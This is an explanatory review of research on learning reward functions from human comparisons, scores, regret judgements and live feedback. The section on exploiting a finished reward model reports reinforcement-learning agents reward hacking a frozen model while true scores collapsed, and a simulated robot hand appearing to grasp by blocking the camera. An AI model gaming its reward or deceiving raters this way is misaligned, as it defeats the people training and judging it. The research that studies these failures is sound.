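When Christiano and colleagues replaced the oracle's choices with exact totals, comparisons kept a clear advantage only on the robot tasks. The program fitted the totals by reducing the squared difference between predicted and true values, which helps to explain this result.

Squared error gives a few large totals too much influence. If the true total of a clip is 300 and the model predicts 270, the squared error is 900, as much as 900 clips that are each wrong by one point. The program may then mainly fit the exact totals of the best clips, even though training an agent that is still learning to stand depends on predicting which of two poor clips is better. With comparisons, the program only has to predict that the clip worth 300 beats a clip worth 5. Once the better clip's predicted total is 5 higher, the loss is 0.058. The allowance for random answers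 keeps the loss from falling below 0.051, so widening the gap further reduces it very little.

The same property makes it hard to learn how large a reward is. Ibarz and colleagues point out that an oracle gives the same answer whether the rewards are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100. The program can learn the difference only from other pairs that connect these values. In Seaquest, their reward model failed to capture how much more the agent earns for surfacing with a full group of divers than for shooting enemies.

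The test therefore measures how easily a program can fit the two kinds of answer, not how well people give them. Christiano and colleagues also write that comparisons are as useful as scores for learning human preferences, but their evidence comes from the oracle too.

A larger test has since weakened the case for comparisons on robot tasks. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) used an oracle to produce six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including six simulated robots. For scores, the researchers divided the range of clip totals into ten equal bands and fitted the band numbers by squared error, and for comparisons they used the Bradley-Terry model. Other kinds of feedback matched or surpassed comparisons across the environments. The researchers say this challenges the "presumed superiority" of comparisons.

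These results don't clearly favor scores. The best results generally came from descriptions, which assign a value to a group of similar states and actions and would be hard to collect from people. Adding errors made the reward models fitted to scores and to comparisons noticeably less accurate. Metz and colleagues also fitted each model once, to a set of 10,000 clips, while the 2017 robots had to learn from 700 comparisons made during training. But if scores from 1 to 10 can do as well as comparisons, the unlimited range of the totals probably explains much of the earlier gap.

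Another option is to keep the scores but change how the program fits them. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) ask a rater to place each recorded run in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Their program takes one run from each class, predicts each run's total reward and ranks the runs by these predictions. It then reduces the mean squared difference between these ranks and the rater's classes. If it correctly ranks the good run at 2 but puts the bad run at 1 and the neutral run at 0, the loss is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. As with comparisons, the model has to get the order right but is free to choose the values.

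With simulated feedback on standard robot tasks, this method matched or outperformed earlier methods based on comparisons and on ratings. Kharyal and colleagues also tested it with human raters on two tasks, where it beat an earlier way of fitting ratings. The human test adds to the evidence about fitting, but it did not collect comparisons, so it doesn't show whether people give ratings or comparisons more reliably. Rankings built from ratings given at different times can also still be wrong if the person's scale shifted in between.

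### Why early comparisons are not enough

A reward model fitted only to early clips can be accurate about those clips and still train the agent badly. In Pong, for example, an untrained agent mostly misses the ball. Raters can easily show that missing is worse than hitting, but few clips show the agent winning a point. As the agent improves, it sustains rallies that it could not before, and the model has to predict rewards for them without having been fitted to similar clips.

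This helps explain the endless Pong rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw when they collected all the comparisons at the start. They attributed the rallies to the model capturing only part of the true reward. Leike and colleagues describe the same failure as overprediction, in which the model gives too much reward to situations it has had no feedback on. The two accounts are compatible. If the model has learned that hitting the ball is good but has learned little about scoring, the agent earns reward for each hit in a rally, and winning a point interrupts this.

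New comparisons would correct this quickly. The program would show a rater part of a rally beside a clip in which the agent wins a point, and she would choose the winning clip. The reward for winning a point would then rise relative to the reward for another hit. But this works only if the agent sometimes wins a point, because the program can only show clips of what the agent has already done.

### Exploiting a finished reward model

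Ibarz and colleagues tested whether the reward model could stop learning once it had been fitted to comparisons from a whole training run. They took the reward model from their most successful run in each of nine Atari games, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent started with a reward model already fitted to 6,800 comparisons, which should have made its task easier.

The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than those trained while the model was still changing, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. During these runs, the reward predicted by the model rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. The agents had found behaviour to which the model wrongly gave a high reward, which is known as reward hacking. Ibarz and colleagues think some of this reward hacking was possible because the model was imprecise about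 when a reward was due, so an agent could collect the reward without completing the event.

During ordinary training, reward hacking soon appears in the clips, and a rater can mark it as worse than the alternative. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. With continued feedback, performance sometimes fell as the predicted reward rose, particularly when the feedback contained errors, but it later recovered.

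The reward model therefore depends on the agent it was trained with. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) examined this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using the Half-Cheetah task and comparisons from an oracle. They varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of questions while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original agent performed better, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model performed worse.

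Their explanation is that a skilled agent produces mostly good clips. The reward model then learns to distinguish good behaviour from slightly better behaviour, but gets few examples of how a poor agent becomes a good one. A new agent starts by acting at random, and the reward model has the least evidence about random behaviour. McKinney and colleagues did not see this effect of longer practice in a simpler grid task, so the effect may depend on the environment.

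In that grid task, the agent should stay inside one of two rooms. Some reward models gave high values to places in the other room that the original agent had rarely visited. Averaging five models largely removed these errors, because the models seldom erred in the same places, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. The three models that Christiano and colleagues averaged may have given similar protection, although they used them mainly to choose questions. Ibarz and colleagues used only one, and it is not known whether averaging would have prevented the failures of their frozen Atari models.

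Later experiments show that a frozen reward model sometimes works. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), an agent trained on a frozen reward model in several tasks. In one run, the predicted reward rose far above what the agent could actually earn while its true performance collapsed, but the effect on average performance was small. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new agents could usually learn from a corrected reward function. But in a glucose monitoring task, performance deteriorated when they trained for much longer than the agent that was used during the correction. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as that agent.

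Continued comparisons cannot correct a reward model when the raters themselves prefer the wrong behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, Ibarz and colleagues' raters prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile for an agent to drop the ball, because it could then make an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human rater penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

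A rater can also misread what a clip shows. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. More comparisons from the same camera would have strengthened the mistake. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

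## What a comparison leaves out

Even a rater who makes no mistakes leaves out a lot when she chooses between two clips. Suppose one robot falls over after one second and another after two. She picks the second robot, and the program stores the same answer as it would if that robot had walked perfectly. The answer doesn't record how much better the winner was or whether both clips were bad.

Knowing whether both clips are bad matters when an agent's actions affect which situations it gets into. If a rater's choices show only the better way to cross ice and the better way to cross grass, a robot has no basis for choosing between ice and grass. The rater could settle this by comparing a clip on ice with a clip on grass, which is a good reason to let clips start from different states. A language model that answers one prompt at a time doesn't choose its prompts, so it can manage without knowing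 whether both answers are bad. But training may improve its answers to some prompts and make others worse, so it still matters how much better one answer is than another.

### When everyone agrees

The Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often raters disagree. If they choose a stride over a shuffle 73% of the time, the stride scores 1 point higher. At 95% the gap is 2.9 points, and at 99% it is 4.6. If they always choose the stride, a wider gap always fits their answers better, so its final size depends on technical details such as the penalty on large network weights.

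But people can agree completely about something that hardly matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two pairs of answers from a language model. In the first pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both pairs, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large. Strong preferences can also disappear when raters want different things and their choices cancel out.

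Whitfill and Slocum also point out that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to measure how often people prefer one option over the other. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling comparisons of similar pairs.

### A small gain against a rare disaster

The size of a preference matters most when an agent has to weigh a frequent small gain against a rare large loss. Suppose a shuffle scores 0 points and a stride scores 1, but one stride in a hundred ends in a fall that breaks the robot's leg and scores −200. A hundred strides then total 99 − 200 = −101 points, so the robot should shuffle.

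Raters always prefer a successful stride to a shuffle, and a shuffle to a broken leg. Since both preferences are unanimous, the program may fit gaps of the same size, say 4 points each. If a shuffle scores 0 and one stride in a hundred breaks a leg, a hundred strides appear to earn 99 × 4 − 4 = 392 points, so the agent learns to stride.

More answers of the same kind would not correct this, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove with a simple gamble in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that is equally likely to win or lose. A loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the risky action averages −0.5 and the agent should play safe. In both cases, a rater who compares the outcomes without error prefers the win to the safe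 result and the safe result to the loss, so even an infinite number of her answers can't show which action is better.

A rater's mistakes would help the program learn the size of a preference, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts fewer mistakes when the gap in reward is larger. But with these rewards, a rater would wrongly prefer the safe result to a win of 11 only about once in 60,000 answers, and a loss of 10 to the safe result about once in 22,000. The program would need hundreds of thousands of answers to tell which mistake was rarer. If all the rewards were a tenth as large, the error rates would be 25% and 27%, and several thousand answers to each question would be enough. The program therefore learns less about the size of a preference from a careful rater than from one who makes more mistakes.

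Asking the rater whether she would rather have the safe result or a coin toss between the win and the loss would settle the matter. Knox and colleagues note that preferences between outcomes reveal only their order, while preferences between gambles can reveal how large each value is. Similarly, a rater could compare a hundred strides, including the fall, with a hundred shuffles. Clips of one or two seconds don't allow this because they are too short to show how often the robot falls.

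### The argument for cardinal feedback

Whitfill and Slocum argue that the same problem affects the training of language models, and that people should therefore give cardinal feedback, which measures how much better one answer is than another. In their example, model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has slightly better wording on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far better overall.

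No training method can always find the model a developer prefers if it uses only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The proof requires only two prompts and two models, each of which gives the better answer to a different prompt. Two developers may agree about which answers are better but care about different prompts. Their comparisons are then identical, so any method selects the same model for both, and that model is the wrong one for one of them.

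Whitfill and Slocum's theorem applies to one developer at a time, so it doesn't cover disagreement between people. They assume that the developer's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, which means that a model's value is the sum of the values of its answers. The comparisons contain no random errors, so the method can't use the frequencies that the Bradley-Terry model relies on. Because the method has to succeed for every possible preference and set of models, the theorem shows that failures can happen, but not how common they are. If one available model gave the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to identify it.

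Training seems to involve trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a different kind of comparison, in which a developer chooses between two models' answers to a whole set of prompts. Her choice would then reflect how much each prompt matters to her. But this takes a lot of time, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a person might need weeks to decide which of two complete models she prefers.

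Some researchers instead asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They proved that fitting these amounts with squared error can find the best model, given accurate amounts for every pair of answers to every prompt. This assumes that an improvement worth twice as much money is twice as valuable. The raters stated amounts but did not pay them.

Five raters assigned values to more than 25,000 pairs and reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. Their values look sensible in the two examples that Whitfill and Slocum print. The raters gave 6.34 to replacing a bare error message with a full answer about data structures, and 0.13 to a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

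The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a rater could also say which model she preferred overall. Over 401 trials, DPO selected the rater's preferred model 83% of the time, and a version fitted to her amounts did so 90% of the time, reducing wrong selections from 67 to 39. Comparisons alone were usually good enough here, but the amounts contained useful information despite any errors the raters made.

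The evidence from full training runs is weaker. On held-out pairs, ordinary DPO and the version trained on the amounts raters would pay both matched people's preferences only about 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by the amount a rater would pay, the version trained on amounts scored 56.7% and ordinary DPO 52.8%. Ordinary DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. On a standard set of prompts, the version trained on amounts beat GPT-4 only 5.9% of the time, compared with 3.8% for ordinary DPO. Training on amounts had a larger advantage in a simulation, where the average reward was 50% higher, but another program supplied the exact size of every gap.

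### Judging decisions instead of adding up rewards

The standard formula also makes an assumption about what people are judging. It assumes that a rater's choice depends on the total reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues object that she also sees where each clip begins and ends, and may care whether the agent acted well. They propose that people prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. When each action has a certain result,

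regret = V\*(start) − [total reward in the clip + V\*(end)]

where V\*(s) is the most reward the agent could still collect from state s. A clip has zero regret if the agent took the best action at every step. To predict a choice, the program puts the negative of each clip's regret into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of its total reward.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step and is five steps from its goal, so V\*(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard formula predicts that a rater will choose each half the time. But the first clip ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while the second clip ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret formula therefore predicts that the rater will choose the first clip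 98% of the time.

The two accounts can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe a clip that shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In a second clip, a car already in danger of crashing escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. The first clip has a total reward of 0 and the second has −5, so a rater who added up rewards would prefer the first. But the first driver went from safety to a certain crash, which is a regret of 100. The second driver has a regret of 0, because a scrape was the best result still possible. A rater who compared regret would therefore prefer the second clip.

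To find out which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to guide a delivery van across a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination added 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and each move subtracted 1 or 2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The workers learned these values as amounts of money, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

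Regret predicted the answers better than total reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. In terms of probability, regret typically gave the person's actual answer about 57% and total reward about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing, so both formulas left much unexplained. In a separate analysis that held the difference in total reward fixed, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

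The choice of formula mattered most when there were few answers. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret formula more often produced a policy close to the best possible. With 180 or more, both formulas always did, although the regret formula usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help the total-reward formula. Without those clips, that formula produced policies worse than random driving.

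This study doesn't show that people always judge decisions. The workers knew the rewards and had practised the task, so they could often recognise a good move. Instructions to judge only what happens in the clip, like those Christiano and colleagues gave their Atari contractors, probably push people towards adding up rewards. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design can influence which they do.

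If a rater does judge decisions, her choices can contain the information that was missing from the gamble, because she weighs the possible gain against the possible loss herself. When a win is worth 11, taking the risk is the right decision even if it fails, so she prefers both the win and the loss to the safe result. When a win is worth 9, she prefers the safe result to both. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always identify a reward function with the correct best policies. But the rater has to know the odds, and the delivery task did not test this because nothing in it happened by chance.

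Regret and live feedback can both be described in terms of advantage, but they use different standards. The regret of a single action is the negative of its optimal advantage, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), where Q\* and V\* assume the best possible behaviour afterwards. MacGlashan and colleagues see live feedback as an advantage measured against the agent's current behaviour, so a step earns praise if the robot usually shuffles. Under the regret account, the same step still falls short if the robot could have taken a stride. So only the live feedback standard changes as the agent gains skill. Neither study asked the same people to give live feedback and compare clips, so it isn't clear whether people change their standard when they switch from one to the other.

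### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge decisions but the program treats their judgments as comparisons of total reward, the fitted function estimates A\* rather than the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) that this mistake often does little harm. The robot that loses 1 point per step gets the same true reward in every direction, but the optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent trained with these numbers as rewards can collect at most 0, and only by taking the best action every time, so its best policy is unchanged.

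The mistake can even make learning easier, because the agent finds out at once whether a step was good. On 100 small grid tasks, Q-learning made faster progress with fitted advantages than with the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest this may explain why the standard formula works so well even though it describes people poorly.

The main danger is the arbitrary zero point. Suppose the fitted values are all 1.5 too high, so that the robot gets a reward of 1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away. It can gain 1 point by stepping away and coming back, and with no discounting it will do this forever instead of finishing. If the values are too low, every such loop loses points, and the robot may end a task it should have continued.

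Researchers can avoid the problem by having the agent take the action with the highest fitted advantage, as TAMER's agent does with predicted scores. The 2023 study compared this approach with treating the advantage as a reward in 1,080 runs on small grids. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which approach would do better from whether the best loop gained or lost points and whether the task should end. Including clips that continue after the end of a task with a reward of zero also reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

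The same idea offers another explanation of how language models learn from comparisons. Developers usually train a model to maximise the predicted value of its next answer, even in a conversation with many turns. This is hard to justify if the fitted function is a reward, because a good answer now could lead to a worse conversation later. If raters have already considered how the conversation is likely to continue, the function is an advantage and developers can safely ignore later turns. Knox and colleagues find this account more consistent, but it reinterprets existing methods, and they did not test it on language models.

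### Asking how much better

Other researchers have kept the two clips side by side but also asked how strongly people prefer one. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) gave people a slider between two videos. The middle means no preference, and each end means a strong preference for the nearer video. They assume that the slider's distance from the middle is proportional to the difference in reward until the slider reaches the end.

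An accurate slider position gives the program much more information than a choice between two clips. Suppose the reward depends only on the weights a person gives to speed and steadiness. Her choice rules out the weights that would have favoured the other clip, while a slider position between the ends gives an equation that the weights must satisfy. In simulated driving tasks, Wilde and colleagues scored how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. After 20 well-chosen questions, the score was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with choices that allowed ties.

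Wilde and colleagues then ran two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot served a drink. Participants could care about the type of drink, the robot's speed and its path around a pan, among other things. They answered ten questions by choosing and ten with a slider. The slider gave significantly better predictions of ten further answers, which were also given on a slider. But participants did not like the robot's final behaviour significantly more with the slider. They also found choosing slightly easier and did not rate the slider as significantly more expressive. Wilde and colleagues suggest that a more complex task might show a clearer difference in the robot's behaviour. Pilot trials led them to assume errors with a standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, more than three times the size of the errors in their main simulations.

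A slider may still fail to represent a rare disaster. Wilde and colleagues' slider moved in steps of 0.1. If a person used the end of the scale for the medical correction worth 100, a wording improvement worth 0.2 would belong at 0.002, which rounds to no preference. Moving the slider even one step to record the improvement would exaggerate its importance.

Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each choice between two clips with a grade from 0 to 1. A grade of 0.5 means that the clips are equal, while 0.87 means a less than absolute preference for one of them. The program fits these grades with the same loss that Christiano and colleagues used for choices. Agents trained on grades earned more reward than those trained on choices in four of five simulated robot tasks, and about the same in the fifth. With 1,400 judgements,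 a swimming robot earned about 350 points when trained on grades and 300 when trained on choices.

Cao and colleagues intended the grades to show how much better one clip was, but a synthetic oracle computed each grade from the winning clip's reward alone. Suppose clip rewards range from 0 to 100 after the program removes extreme values. A clip worth 90 gets a grade of 0.95 against a clip worth 89, which the Bradley-Terry model fits with a gap of 2.9. A clip worth 10 gets only 0.55 against a clip worth 0, which implies a gap of 0.2, although the true gap is ten times as large as in the first pair. The grades therefore reflect how good the better clip was, which a plain choice also leaves out. The experiment doesn't show whether people could give such grades consistently, or how much harder this would be than choosing.

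Another approach is to ask for scores but show the rater earlier examples. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a person scores a recording of a whole run from 0 to 10. The screen also shows four runs she has already scored, two with similar predicted rewards and two with similar movements. She can correct the earlier scores or skip a run that is too hard to judge. This makes scoring partly comparative, since she has to decide where the new run belongs among the old ones. Seeing how strict she was before should also make her scale shift less.

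The program then turns the scores back into comparisons. It can pair any two scored runs, so 300 scores provide up to 44,850 pairs, although these are far from independent. The probability it assigns to the higher-scored run being better rises only slightly with the difference in scores, from 0.944 at 1 point to 0.990 at 5 points. In the Bradley-Terry model, these probabilities imply gaps of 2.8 and 4.6. A score difference five times as large therefore produces a gap only about 1.6 times as large, and most of the information about how much better one run is gets lost.

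In four simulated robot tasks, this method did as well as or better than PEBBLE, even though PEBBLE received more than three times as many judgements. A scripted teacher supplied the judgements for both. Each of this method's scores covered a run of 250 or 300 steps, while each of PEBBLE's comparisons covered two 50-step clips, so a person might have had to watch about as much footage with either method.

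Liu and colleagues also had people train a simulated robot arm to press a button, which took each person about 300 scores. They give the number of people as two in one place and four in another. The test shows that people can train an agent this way, but the researchers did not measure how easy the scoring was or whether the four examples made the scores more consistent. A rater who checks all four examples may also spend longer on one score than on choosing between two clips.

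## Live scores in deep reinforcement learning since 2017

Liu and colleagues could show raters their own earlier scores because the raters were judging recordings and could take their time, whereas a live trainer has to keep watching the agent. Some researchers kept using live scoring after 2017 because it can train an agent in minutes and doesn't need a simulator running in the background.

### Fifteen minutes of bowling

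Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER on Atari Bowling because leading deep reinforcement learning algorithms played it badly. Even after days of training, several scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, probably because the game rarely awards points.

Nine people each trained an agent. They first played two games themselves and practised giving feedback for ten minutes. Each trainer then watched a new agent play for 15 minutes at about 20 steps a second, signalling whether its behaviour was good or bad. Trainers sent about one signal every 25 steps, or roughly 700 in a session, though the paper gives a typical total of around 1,000.

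This is very little feedback for a deep network, so the researchers trained most of the network in advance. They used images from an agent acting at random to fit a network that compresses two game screens, or 51,200 numbers, into 100 numbers. The trainer's signals then adjusted only a small network that predicts her score for each of the game's four actions from those 100 numbers. The program applied each signal to everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, and it stored the signals to learn from them repeatedly.

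After seven minutes, or about 8,400 steps, the agents scored more on average than their trainers had. After 15 minutes they had overtaken a professional game tester. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same time. The original TAMER, which five people tried, also learned nothing useful because its linear model is too simple to learn from pixels.

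The result is impressive for 15 minutes of work, but it comes from one game with four actions. Deep TAMER did badly on simulated robots in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). On a walking task, its final reward was 33, compared with 363 for R-PEBBLE, a version of PEBBLE that learns from scores. The rewards were 31 and 522 on a running task, and 74 and 544 on a task with a four-legged robot. Since both methods used scores, the gap can't be due to using scores instead of comparisons. A more likely reason is that Deep TAMER's agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted score, without planning for later ones.

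*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) similarly extended COACH to deep networks. Its Deep COACH agents learned tasks in Minecraft from pixels, with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. Like COACH, Deep COACH treats a score as a judgement of the agent's current behaviour, so stored scores are awkward to reuse once that behaviour has changed. It therefore weights old scores according to how likely the agent now is to repeat the scored action.

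### The same clips, judged twice

Most of these systems let the trainer rate behavior only as good or bad, partly because researchers expected finer scores to be unreliable. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested that expectation with 90 online workers. Half judged a robot arm's attempts to press a button as good or bad, and the other half scored them from 0 to 10. The workers watched recordings, so the scoring wasn't strictly live, but each three-second clip showed a single action and the clips ran in order, much as a live trainer would see them.

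Each worker judged 200 clips, and the second 100 were an exact repeat of the first. The researchers didn't tell the workers this, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand didn't notice. The table shows how often workers gave the same clip the same judgement. The last column gives the agreement expected from picking options at random with equal probability.

| Judgement | Agreement with own earlier judgement | Agreement from random answers |
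|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as good-or-bad judgements if small differences are ignored. Their two-point allowance is generous, since it counts a 4 and a 6 as agreement although the first may be mild criticism and the second mild praise. But random scores would agree less often under this rule than random good-or-bad judgements, so the allowance doesn't obviously favour scores. Scoring also took no longer, as both groups finished the study in about 30 minutes.

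The repeated clips also show that people's judgements of the same behaviour change. Of the 90 workers, 48 were noticeably more generous the second time and 26 were noticeably harsher. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 people who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who chose between good and bad. A finer scale makes small changes easier to detect, which may explain some of the difference between the groups.

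To correct for such differences, Yu and colleagues propose a filter called STEADY, which sorts each person's scores into a positive and a negative group. It splits the first 20 scores at their average, then adds each later score to whichever group leaves the two groups furthest apart. It weights the score more heavily the further it lies from the opposite group. If a rater's positive scores centre on 8 and negative scores on 3, a 10 counts as strong praise and a 6 as weak praise. For a more generous rater, whose groups centre on 9 and 6, a 6 counts as criticism.

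The researchers used TAMER to train one agent on each person's judgements and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. Rewards could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on filtered scores earned 4.2 points more on average than those trained on good-or-bad judgements, and 5.1 more than those trained on raw scores with 5 subtracted. So without the filter, the finer scale had no advantage. The filter should help most with lasting differences between people, because it keeps all of a rater's earlier scores and would adapt slowly if she became stricter during a session.

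### Fifty people with a mouse

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, tested live scoring on 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the games. Most earlier studies had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers. The trainer moves a mouse over a window on the screen instead of pressing keys, and the mouse's position gives a score between −1 and 1 at every step. The program therefore doesn't have to interpret silence. However, a trainer who stops paying attention may leave the mouse where it is, and the program would then keep recording her last score.

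The participants trained agents in three games: a modified version of Atari Bowling, Find Treasure, and Hide-and-Seek. In Find Treasure, the agent has 15 seconds to search a maze it can only partly see. It receives 10 points for reaching the treasure and loses 1 point for every step. Hide-and-Seek has the same rewards, but the agent has to catch an opponent that moves away.

GUIDE adds the trainer's score to the game's reward and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the total. In Sophie's Kitchen, adding up human praise like this risked teaching the agent to repeat praised actions forever. The two maze games largely avoid this danger because the trainer's score is at most 1, which only cancels the penalty for a step. An agent that wanders around and gets the top score at every step earns 0, while one that finds the treasure earns 10.

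To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program applies each score to what happened 2 seconds earlier in Bowling, or 1 second earlier in the mazes. The researchers chose these delays by trying the games themselves. While the trainer scores, a second network learns to predict her scores from the game images and the agent's actions. After ten minutes she leaves, and this network supplies the scores for another ten minutes of training.

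In the maze games, agents with human scores had a success rate up to 30% higher than agents that learned only from the game's reward, and reached the same level in less than half the time. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. Zhang and colleagues also report that GUIDE beat their improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points with all 50 trainers. That comparison is weak evidence for the value of a continuous score, though, because Deep TAMER learned from human feedback alone while GUIDE also received the game's reward.

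The results depended on who trained the agent. Before the games, participants took six short tests of abilities such as reaction time and mental rotation of shapes. The 15 people who scored highest on these tests trained better agents than the group as a whole. Zhang and colleagues did not look for a way to reduce these differences.

### Turning live scores into comparisons

GUIDE's second network has to predict exact scores, so a shift in the trainer's scale during the session can make its predictions wrong, just as pooling scores from different days can.

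Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, avoid this by comparing only scores that a trainer gave within a few seconds of each other. They reused the recordings from GUIDE, in which each score applies to a short stretch of three images. Their program takes a window of ten consecutive scores, which covers five seconds, and forms all 45 pairs. In each pair, the stretch with the higher score counts as preferred, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), in which case the program treats them as a tie. It then moves the window forward by one score and repeats. It fits a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, as Christiano and colleagues did with real comparisons.

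The short windows largely cancel gradual changes in how a trainer uses the scale, but not changes in which behavior the trainer prefers. Ji and Chen suggest that trainers may reward an agent for exploring at first and punish it for exploring later, once they expect it to head for the treasure. If a trainer first scores exploring above heading for the treasure and later reverses that order, pairs from the two periods contradict each other however short the windows are.

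Ji and Chen tested the reward models after the trainer had left. All the agents started from where GUIDE had left them after five minutes of live scoring in Bowling and ten in the maze games. They then trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the mazes. With the 15 trainers who had done best on the cognitive tests, reward models fitted to pairs beat those fitted to scores in all three games. With all 50 trainers, the models fitted to pairs did slightly worse in Find Treasure.

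A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines feedback from all the trainers. It first fits a separate reward model to each person's pairs. All 50 models then vote on which stretch in each pair is better, and the program fits a final model to the share of votes. If 35 models pick the first stretch and 15 the second, the label is 0.7. This version performed best overall, both with the 15 trainers and with all 50. In the maze games, it also beat a hand-written reward based on the agent's distance to the target and the area it had explored.

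In the maze games, where the trainers' judgements were more likely to conflict, voting did better than putting everyone's data into one model. The paper describes the Bowling result in two incompatible ways, so the single model may have done as well as voting there, or better. Recording the size of each majority also worked better than recording only which side won.

The votes require more than eight hours of human time, because fifty people each train for ten minutes. That is longer than Christiano and colleagues' raters spent on an Atari game. An agent trained by one person takes only ten minutes of human time, but it is a different agent from the one that uses the votes.

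### How good the evidence of drift is

Unlike most research on scores and comparisons, Pref-GUIDE used the same people's mouse movements throughout and changed only the way of fitting them. Its results with the 15 best trainers are good evidence that a program can learn more from the local order of live scores than from their exact values.

Ji and Chen never asked anyone to compare anything, so their work isn't evidence that people compare better than they score. Turning scores into pairs adds no information. A trainer who scores steadily for ten minutes gives about 1,200 scores, which the program turns into roughly 10,800 different pairs. Most scores appear in 18 of them, so one careless movement of the mouse affects many pairs. Keeping the scores and subtracting each window's average before fitting them would remove a slow change in strictness just as well, but Ji and Chen did not try it.

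The researchers' main evidence that scores drift is visual. An image-recognition network placed similar stretches of play close together on a map, and the researchers coloured each point by its score. In the maze games, neighbouring points often had very different colours. The researchers also picked out pairs of nearly identical stretches at least 100 steps apart in one participant's sessions, and these too had received very different scores. The pattern was weaker in Bowling.

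These pictures show that the scores were inconsistent, but not that they changed in any particular direction. Random errors, a wandering mouse or a badly estimated delay would also give similar stretches different colours. The paper doesn't measure how scores for similar behaviour changed over the session, or how much of the variation was due to time.

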